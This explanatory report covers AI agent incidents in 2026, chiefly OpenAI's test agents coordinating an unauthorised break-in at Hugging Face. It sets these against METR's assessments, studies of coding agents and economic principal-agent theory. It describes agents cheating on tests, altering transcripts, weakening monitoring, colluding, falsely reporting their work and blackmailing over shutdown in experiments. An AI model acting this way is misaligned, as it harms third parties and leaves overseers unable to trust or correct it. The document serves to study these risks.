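OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied them with software, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models' abilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning.

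The agents were trying to get a passing score. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and in their reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

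Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI emphasizes the search for ready-made solutions more, though it also describes agents that kept attacking days after they had the right flag. In both explanations, the agents were cheating on a test. The attack could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they got the flag.

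Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Some refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack took part in it.

### How OpenAI found out

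The first signs appeared two months before the break-in. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note for other agents on the software server | None recorded |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages |
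| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity made the server fail | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and revoked their credentials |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents set up a new message board | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories | None recorded at OpenAI |
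| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and found credentials that agents had taken from Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI realised this nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The two companies compared their findings and found that Hugging Face had already replaced some of the same credentials during its own investigation.

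OpenAI found the answer through an alert about a separate attack on its own systems. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a group of OpenAI machines. They could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

As at Société Générale, people had seen parts of the problem earlier without stopping it. The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure either did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. They treated the failure as a security problem and fixed the weaknesses they found. The repairs also wiped the old messages, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them.

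OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI later ran its monitoring system over the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had been improving its monitors with this incident in mind. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they had let the test continue.

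### Attempts to alter the records

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to change them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed clear interest in doing so. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done.

All the false entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Some agents also aimed to erase earlier entries that showed them obtaining a flag improperly, but the investigators found no case of an agent succeeding by 13 July, the last day they examined. In the cases they saw, agents that gave a reason for tampering said it was to fool the automated scorer, and none mentioned deceiving OpenAI's staff. But a false record can mislead people whatever its purpose, and an agent that can fake a transcript for a scorer could also fake one for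 an auditor.

The investigators could not rule out subtler alterations, which would by design be harder to find. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) of METR argues that AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He warns that this evidence is useful only while agents cannot tamper with the systems that record it. The July transcripts support both points, since the tampering was crude but some of it worked.

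### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. From 26 May, they made some edits under the name of one of its administrators, in one case using an account name that differed by a single look-alike letter. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the incident became public in September and that OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such cases because it makes software sound like a person. He also describes a security test at the British government's AI Security Institute in which agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people.

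On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Developers other than OpenAI have had such incidents too. Axios reports that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That number is a poor guide to severity, because an episode could be anything from a shortcut on a test to a break-in.

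### METR's collection of incidents

METR has tried to grade the severity of such incidents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR compiled the list before the Hugging Face break-in and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within the limits of its task. At higher levels, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the cases within each level, judging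 overreach by how hard the same actions would have been for a person and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. In July, OpenAI had suitable monitors but did not apply them to the tests concerned. The cases OpenAI described in October suggest that agents may since have begun to interfere with monitoring.

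The collection cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave or to determine which company's models are worst. Eighteen cases come from METR's evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and only three come from OpenAI. This difference probably has more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how its models behave. The remaining two cases were supplied anonymously by one or two companies.

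### Could agents have set up on their own?

METR used this evidence in a broader assessment of four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside these companies could have started a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on a company's systems without its knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

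The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do, all of which they would need to run a hidden deployment.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Citing METR's work, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that at least 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. An agent trying to finish its task might still start a small rogue deployment to get more computing time, but it would have less reason to keep the deployment going afterwards.

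Agents' opportunity to act without permission depended on the companies' monitoring, which caught many real instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring by spending weeks inside the company playing a misaligned model, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in notes that the monitors could not see. The most capable models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a monitor could have read their plans. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher had done.

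METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running while the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The agents in the July incident came closer to such a deployment than those in METR's earlier cases, because they gained access to computers outside OpenAI and kept using them for days. But the models directing the attack were still running on OpenAI's systems, as part of a test the company had started. Activity on Hugging Face's systems fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many of the test runs had ended, including those of the agents that had coordinated the attack.

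METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from its assessment without METR disclosing it, and that companies could remove unpublished information about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. These concessions make the assessment better evidence that a company had problems than that it was safe, since METR had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

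### Misbehaviour in ordinary use

Collections of incidents leave out the many tasks where nothing went wrong. Two reviews of ordinary coding work give a better idea of how often things go wrong.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and her colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2%. One agent removed a test it had failed to convert to a new system, then reported the conversion as complete. Others added code to the main version of a project without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

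Google DeepMind analysed about a million coding-agent tasks. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that most of the problems DeepMind's monitor flagged came from overeager agents rather than malicious intent. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) says that most reflected misunderstood instructions. For example, an agent might delete files it wrongly thought it was meant to remove. DeepMind used the findings to build a live monitor that is meant to catch unintended actions, such as deleting data, by an agent called Gemini Spark.

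This is useful evidence against treating every unauthorised action as a plot. But it covers only what the monitor flagged, and the monitor is less likely to flag a carefully concealed action than a clumsy mistake. "Most" also allows for some worse cases. Even if only one task in 10,000 involved deliberate deception, a million tasks would include 100 such tasks.

DeepMind also relies on AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that this arrangement breaks down if the monitor protects its peer by not reporting failures. The July incident makes her concern more plausible, since many agents helped others with unauthorised work at some risk to their own scores. But the agents in that incident shared a message board and a problem to solve, which a monitor and the agent it supervises would normally lack.

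### What experiments add

Experiments let researchers vary the circumstances and repeat the same situation many times, but the situations are invented. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes an early example, the simulated trader that hid an inside tip from its manager. The researchers put the trader, OpenAI's GPT-4, under pressure by having its firm do badly and its manager demand better results. It traded illegally on the tip in about three quarters of the runs, and in roughly nine tenths of those it gave a false reason for the trade.

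The 2023 simulation used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In late 2024 Apollo reported that after o1, a newer OpenAI model, had schemed against its instructions in a test, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. Zhang found that by 2026 agents were giving false reports in real coding work. The 2023 simulation is still useful for showing that a model could mislead the people it works for without being told to lie, though it is no longer needed to show that models can mislead them at all.

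For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and access to the email of invented companies. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, some agents leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Agents that were told not to do such things did them less often, but did not stop entirely.

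The usual objection is that Anthropic contrived these scenarios. A real agent would rarely find news of its own replacement and material for blackmail in the same few emails, with so few other ways to respond. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The blackmail rate therefore does not predict what agents will do in actual companies.

More recent tests at Google DeepMind support the objection. Gemini misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulations across 17 scenarios, and the rate fell to nearly zero as the scenarios became more realistic, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, however, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Models may behave better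 when they recognise a test, which would make test results falsely reassuring.

This explanation does not fit DeepMind's result very well. If Gemini had behaved well only because it recognised the tests, it should have misbehaved more often as they grew more realistic, since realistic tests should be harder to recognise. But the two companies tested different models about a year apart, and a model's remark that a situation is real may not reflect what determines its behaviour. METR gave little weight to experiments of this kind in its assessment. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence because OpenAI was trying to measure the agents' skill, not to tempt them into attacking another company.

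### How long any of it lasted

None of this evidence shows an AI agent running a hidden scheme inside a company for months. The closest known case is the unauthorised communication among OpenAI's agents, which lasted about ten weeks, from the first note on 12 May to the shutdown on 20 July. But many agents took part, across separate training runs and tests, and OpenAI wiped their messages in between. The agents also left the messages where staff could find them, and an internal team noticed some within about two weeks. The agents used the access they gained to work on their assigned tasks or to cheat on them, and there is no sign that they were building up resources for later.

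This record would omit a well-hidden scheme, just as court files omit undetected frauds. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

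## Does economic theory say that more capable agents cheat more?

We also cannot tell from the record of AI misbehaviour what more capable agents would do. Economists have a general theory of people who act for others and might cheat them. They call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, and they assume the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. Rogue traders fit this description well. Since 2019 economists and AI researchers have argued about whether we can also use the theory to learn anything about powerful AI.

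### When stealing pays

Maria handles payments for a firm and could steal £1 million. If nobody notices, she keeps both the money and her job. If the firm catches her, it takes the money back and dismisses her, and she has to settle for the next best job she can find. Let b be the sum she could steal and p the chance that the firm catches her. Let m be how much more her present job is worth to her than the next best one, over all the years she expects to stay. Stealing gains her b with probability 1 − p and costs her m with probability p, so it does not pay if

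p × m ≥ (1 − p) × b.

The job must therefore be worth at least b(1 − p)/p more to her than the alternative.

| Chance of detection (p) | Premium that keeps Maria from stealing £1m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | £1m |
| 0.2 | £4m |
| 0.1 | £9m |
| 0.02 | £49m |

Becker and Stigler developed this model in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) for police officers and other officials who might take bribes. Maria's premium is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond her market pay because the principal cannot watch her fully. The firm pays her this rent for staying honest. If it refuses, she may take a rent anyway by stealing.

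Competition for the job does not remove the rent, because an applicant who offered to work for less would then gain by stealing. Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job instead. If Maria pays £4 million to be hired and earns it back through higher wages, she ends up with only market pay but still has £4 million to lose. In principle the firm could then charge a higher fee and stop nearly all its checks. But Olken points out in the MIT course notes *Corruption Lecture* that high fees would encourage employers to dismiss people without cause.

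Olken randomly chose some Indonesian villages that were building roads and raised their chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. About 19% of the spending on the main items went missing in those villages, compared with 28% in the others. The auditors reported some problem in 90% of the villages they checked, but most were breaches of procedure, which do not prove theft. So the chance of punishment, p in the formula, can stay well below 1 even when an audit is certain.

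The formula has no term for capability. A more capable employee may hide a theft better, which lowers p, or find larger sums to steal, which raises b. Either change raises the premium her employer has to pay. But if employers pay well for good work, she also has a better job to lose. The model therefore can't predict whether more capable employees cheat more unless we specify which of these terms capability changes, and by how much.

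### A trader with little left to lose

Maria can lose only what is hers. A trader can lose the bank's money too, while his own loss is limited, as Rusnak's was.

Suppose a trader has secretly lost £10 million, and his job is worth £1 million more to him than his next best option. If he confesses, he loses the job. He could instead make a bet with a 10% chance of winning back the £10 million and a 90% chance of losing another £10 million. On average, the bet costs the bank £8 million. But it is worth £100,000 to the trader, because it gives him a 10% chance of keeping the £1 million advantage, as long as the punishment for hiding £20 million is no worse than for hiding £10 million. Prison sentences do get longer as losses grow, but not in proportion. This is one way to explain why Leeson's bets kept growing.

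A pay premium of £4 million gives the trader a stronger reason not to break the rules in the first place, but once he has a loss to hide, it makes the same bad bet worth £400,000 to him.

Limits on risk may not solve the problem. Allfirst's limit applied to the tenth-worst of 1,000 simulated losses, so a position that ruined the bank in only five of the simulations could have passed. *Curbing rogue behaviour*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, considers a trader who minds each additional loss less as his losses grow. It finds that he could obey this kind of limit, or one based on the average of the worst losses, and still use options to make a large profit very likely, at the risk of a rare but catastrophic loss.

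*Rogue traders* (Dong, Guasoni and Mayerhofer, 2023) models a trader who can fake skill through a fraud that usually earns small gains but occasionally bankrupts the firm. Traders in the model stay honest if they own a large enough share of the capital at risk, and more skilful traders need a smaller share. Greater skill at making money honestly therefore reduces cheating in this model, but a trader who was merely better at hiding fraud would have no such reason to stay honest.

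### Christiano's warning and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how AI systems that seek influence could spread through institutions. Developers train AI by trying many variants and keeping those that perform well. A variant that sought influence would also perform well, because good work is a good way to gain influence. If developers favour systems that seem trustworthy, they may only be rewarding systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He expected them to be useful and look harmless at first, then stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together.

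Maria's case shows why this kind of patience can be rational. With a premium of £4 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, she has no reason to steal £1 million, but stealing £2 million would be worth the risk. Her clean record with small sums is therefore weak evidence of what she would do with a large one. Some evidence suggests that people do think ahead like this. Olken describes research by Niehaus and Sukhtankar on an Indian public works programme, in which officials stole less from one type of project when they could expect to steal more from another, apparently because they did not want to lose a lucrative position.

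The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists had learned about agents. Hanson found it plausible that agency rents and losses grow roughly in line with the activity, so that agents take about twice as much when twice as much gets done. He knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble when everything else is equal, and noted that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse by choosing more capable people. He wrote that anyone who thought AI would be radically different should have to make the case.

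Hanson's proportional scaling holds in Maria's model if the chance of detection stays the same. If she could steal ten times as much, the premium would rise tenfold, from £4 million to £40 million. But if she also became ten times harder to catch, so that p fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the premium would be £490 million, more than 120 times the original. Proportional scaling therefore depends heavily on the condition that "everything else is equal". Hanson says agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when they can easily coordinate, and when they are hard to replace. More capable AI could well be better at hiding its actions and coordinating, though a company that can run many copies of a model should find any one of them easy to replace.

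A principal can also refuse to hire. If Maria's work is worth £3 million more to the firm than her market pay, and the premium is £4 million, the firm does better without her. A principal who knows b, p and m should therefore never expect to lose by delegating, however clever the agent is, so there is good reason to expect modest losses when principals understand the risks. Barings' managers didn't understand them. They thought they were paying for arbitrage, so they had no reason to compare Leeson's profits with what he could cost them. The young monarch would need similar knowledge of the people running the kingdom.

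### What the economic literature leaves out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research Hanson had relied on and consulted several economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that the research was not evidence against Christiano's scenario, nor much evidence for it.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding about rents. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually high ones. In his scenario, AI systems collect ordinary rents for years, and the main harm comes later, from what they do with the influence they have gained. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, economists do not count the death as an agency rent. Evidence that rents are usually modest therefore does not rule out this scenario, though it suggests that AI systems would gain influence slowly.

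Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had rarely studied agents who are cleverer than their principals. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The perfectly rational agents in Hanson's argument usually work for perfectly rational principals. In most of these models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take, whereas many fears about AI concern an action that nobody has thought of. Carlier and Davidson thought that economists would learn little from adding such an action to a model, because the result would follow almost directly from the assumption.

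Hanson objected to this in the comments. He argued that any theory makes assumptions someone can question, and that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do. He said economists would have good reason to model that ignorance if it mattered much. He added that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions are obvious, as with supply and demand. He is right that such ignorance is common, and Barings and UBS are both examples. But employees at those firms were about as capable as their managers, so these cases are weak evidence about agents much more capable than the people managing them.

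Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong argued that Hanson's whole case depended on institutions being able to catch and punish AI agents. Carlier and Davidson thought this was a reasonable assumption for AI systems about as capable as people. They added that if contracts with AI proved unenforceable, people would soon notice and stop using it. The human frauds make this last claim doubtful, because they show that an employer may not notice a breach for years. Dixon kept Crundwell on for two decades because her work seemed satisfactory.

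### Newer models of AI agents

Carlier and Davidson found no economic research on rents taken by AI agents, but economists have since modeled AI agents directly. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) studied a principal who does not know whether an AI system is on her side. Their model covers only complete alignment or complete misalignment, and a single decision about which patients to treat.

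*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models AI systems that vary in both ability and bias. Its main assumption is that a capable system can fail a test on purpose, but an incapable one cannot fake a pass. Suppose a company uses AI to buy equipment, and each purchase should cost between nothing and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. A weak system cannot handle purchases above £800,000 and tends to overspend by £100,000. A strong system can handle any purchase but tends to overspend by £400,000. In the model, the best spending limit is £1 million minus the system's usual overspend, so the company should limit the strong system to £600,000 and can let the weak one spend up to its own maximum of £800,000. But the strong system can then fail the company's tests on purpose to get the looser limit.

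Bergemann and colleagues show that if greater capability goes with greater bias, as in this example, testing doesn't help the company, which can do no better than set one limit for both systems. If more capable systems are less biased, the strong one gets the looser limit and has no reason to fail the test, and the company does as well as if it knew everything about both. Whether more capable agents cause more trouble therefore depends on how bias changes with capability, which economic theory cannot determine.

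Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to the argument Hanson asked for. They consider an agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes and only roughly matches what its designers want. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent will produce a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, although one acting at random would be safe. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would probably never get a change accepted, but a very capable agent could find extreme ways to improve its score that its designers had never considered.

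They also prove that the right limit on capability produces valuable results. Greater capability can therefore help for a long time before it becomes dangerous, which would fit Hanson's view of the past. A 2022 experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt shows a milder version of the effect. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), they found that more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed measure while doing worse at what it was meant to capture. But the proof depends on the objective staying fixed, and developers can usually correct a bad objective after they see the results. They couldn't rely on this if the first serious failure were irreversible, or if the agent could hide its failures.

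### What would an AI agent lose?

The term m is the hardest to apply to AI. Maria loses her job and its wages, but an AI agent has neither. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages, so an agent's rent would be extra computing time for its own purposes. That works only if the agent has such purposes and would mind losing the computing time. It is also unclear who would bear the loss. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that an AI system may split its task among several subagents. Stopping one leaves other copies of the same model running, while retraining the model would affect future copies that had done nothing wrong.

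In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, avoids the problem by leaving dismissal out. The paper imagines an agent that values both its firm's profit and a score its owner does not care about, such as passing a test without doing the real work. The agent diverts computing power to the score until the expected profit lost by diverting a little more would matter to it as much as the score gained. If agents throughout the economy divert more, demand for workers falls and wages fall with it. Useful computing then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss that would reduce profits and leave the scores untouched, which weakens this restraint. All of this requires the agent to care about profit. Pinter asked AI models for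 plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion, but AI models are a poor source for such figures because they are the kind of system under suspicion.

The effect of pay is also unclear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that incentive pay, the usual remedy for a manager's divided interests, "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. Bergemann and colleagues, by contrast, treat rewards as a powerful tool because they can cost the developer nothing. Even Maria's £49 million premium would be free if it consisted of points in a training program. The two views are compatible if rewards shape an agent during training but a promise of money has no effect on it afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues also accept that an AI's "preferences" may be only a convenient description of consistent behaviour. The formula could still predict what such an agent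 does, but only after someone measured how it responds to different risks and rewards.

An agent with no job to protect might also lack the trader's reason to gamble after a loss. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that AI trading agents did not take more risk or trade more often after losing money, and kept to their limit on open positions in 23 of 24 runs. These agents were following set trading rules and had no losses to conceal, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with losses to conceal would behave.

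The chance of detection, p, has a much clearer meaning. A company can give copies of an agent thousands of opportunities to cheat and count how often its monitors catch the cheating, which Barings could never have done with Leeson. The count will overstate p if the agent recognises the tests and cheats only when it expects to succeed.

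## Which parts of the comparison hold for AI systems, and which fail?

AI agents differ from human employees in several ways, some of which help the company and some of which help the agent. Published comparisons of the two mostly cover their similarities.

### Who makes the comparison

Pistillo and colleagues make the boldest claim, in a memorandum that calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. They argue that AI models now have both authorised access and the ability to do damage with it. As evidence that models can do damage, they list misbehaviour researchers have seen in tests and match it with offences security officers already know. For example, a model that secretly reports its user to outsiders would be leaking, and one that copies itself to another computer might be committing theft. They add that AI could be the greater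 risk, because governments have programmes for vetting and monitoring people but not models.

This argument is weakest where it moves from tests to real use. According to the memorandum itself, a model's behaviour in an adversarial test may not carry over to deployment. The memorandum therefore shows that AI models could do the same kinds of harm as people, but not that they are as likely to do it or could keep it up for as long. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of real behaviour, but the agents had access for only days.

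*I'm Sorry Dave* is more cautious. Its authors are Paul Martin, who once headed the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute. They describe human insiders by characteristics such as how deliberately they act, how well they conceal it and when they turn against the organisation, and argue that the same characteristics make sense for AI. They also review the usual security measures and find that checks on a job applicant's identity, criminal record or debts have no direct equivalent for a model, but that most measures used after hiring do, including limits on access and the investigation of leads.

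Martin and Mercer's least convincing argument is that current models are not self-aware and so are unlikely to turn hostile just because they are about to be decommissioned. An agent does not need to be self-aware to act on information about its own replacement. Several models acted on such information in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, although the scenario was contrived.

McCallum starts from the rogue trader's cycle of hiding losses and trading more to recover them. In a hypothetical parallel, an agent records sales that never took place, and nobody would notice until an investor or a budget review checked them. In the real cases McCallum mentions, however, agents deleted emails and wiped a company's database, and people noticed at once. A trader also continues because he hopes to win the money back. For the comparison to hold, an agent would need a comparable reason to keep adding false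 sales, and McCallum doesn't give one.

### Access

The comparison holds best for authorised access. Leeson and Iguchi could each trade and also handle the records of their trades. Martin and Mercer point out that companies use AI largely because it can process a lot of information quickly, so they tend to give it wide access. Pistillo and colleagues report that by 2026 AI models were running even on the US military's classified networks, and that the military's general AI platform had more than 1.3 million users.

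A company can grant an AI agent access for a single task, withdraw it afterwards and delete what the agent learned, an option it lacks with an employee. Société Générale could not make Kerviel forget what he had learned in the middle office about the timing of its checks. This option helps only if the company uses it, and a company in a hurry may find it easier to give an agent broad access and leave that access in place.

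### Records and explanations

Crundwell and Iguchi kept their frauds going for so long partly because they controlled their own records. An AI agent also usually writes the report on its own work, but the computer system separately logs the commands it ran and their effects.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, show how useful that separation can be. They gave nine models everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment services, and put them under pressure, for example by limiting how often they could query a service. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while clearing out an email account. It reported that it had deleted every message it was supposed to, but the log made it obvious that it had deleted nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users most often of the nine, GPT-6 Astra did so rarely, and Claude Opus 5 never did in any run that received a clear verdict.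 The exact ranking deserves some caution because the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models, though the contradiction between report and log does not depend on the judge.

Complete logs therefore give the host an advantage, but only if someone compares them with the agent's statements and the agent cannot change them. In the July incident, some of the transcripts could be changed by the agent.

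Agents can also give plausible answers to questions. In another of the tests, GLM 5.3 FlashX failed to return any goods to a shop, then made up the shop's responses, including reference numbers for the returns. Kerviel similarly forged emails from other banks. Martin and Mercer warn that if a model is usually right, people may trust it more and miss one very damaging falsehood. Leeson and Rusnak benefited from similar trust.

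A manager has no social reason to go easy on an AI agent and can check its answers repeatedly without fear of offending it. By contrast, Rusnak's boss worried that Rusnak would resign if staff pressed him about his confirmations, and a promise of champagne helped Kerviel with an accountant. How much this helps the host depends on what it checks the agent's answers against. Asking Kerviel for a better explanation would have achieved little, and the same is probably true of a fluent language model.

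### Colleagues

Human fraud is most often detected through tips, but tips could be much less useful for detecting exploitation by an AI agent, because the agent may work most closely with copies of the same model.

Suppose ten colleagues notice a fraud and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the ten are copies of one AI model that always respond in the same way, the chance stays at 10%. For real copies, it is somewhere in between, because the same model can act differently in different circumstances. For example, some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

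It is also unclear what an agent would report. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a company's chief executive orders an agent to delete the messages of an employee who has found evidence of fraud. Some models reasoned that they had to obey. In different tests, other models went too far the other way and sent confidential information to outsiders without permission. Both kinds of test concern wrongdoing by people, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would report another agent.

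Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check one another, as human colleagues might. Models differed widely in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which supports this suggestion, since a model that often misleads users may be better checked by one that rarely does than by a copy of itself. Copies of a single model differ from human colleagues in a way that mostly helps the agent. This difference would help the host only if the company had good evidence that its model reliably reported misconduct, because every copy would then tend to do so.

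An agent can also have human colleagues. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a written argument for the safety of one company's AI with British guidance on human insiders. It describes it as surprising that the argument did not cover whether the AI might influence employees or make a dishonest one more capable. Kerviel's trading assistant was useful to him whether or not the assistant knew about the fraud, and an agent could be in the position of either Kerviel or the assistant.

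### Enforced absence

Crundwell's fraud ended because someone else asked for the bank statements while she was away. AI agents don't take holidays, but a company can stop one at any time. McCallum suggests periodically clearing an agent's memory or replacing it with a new one. This would be far cheaper than sending a trader on leave, and a company could do it every day.

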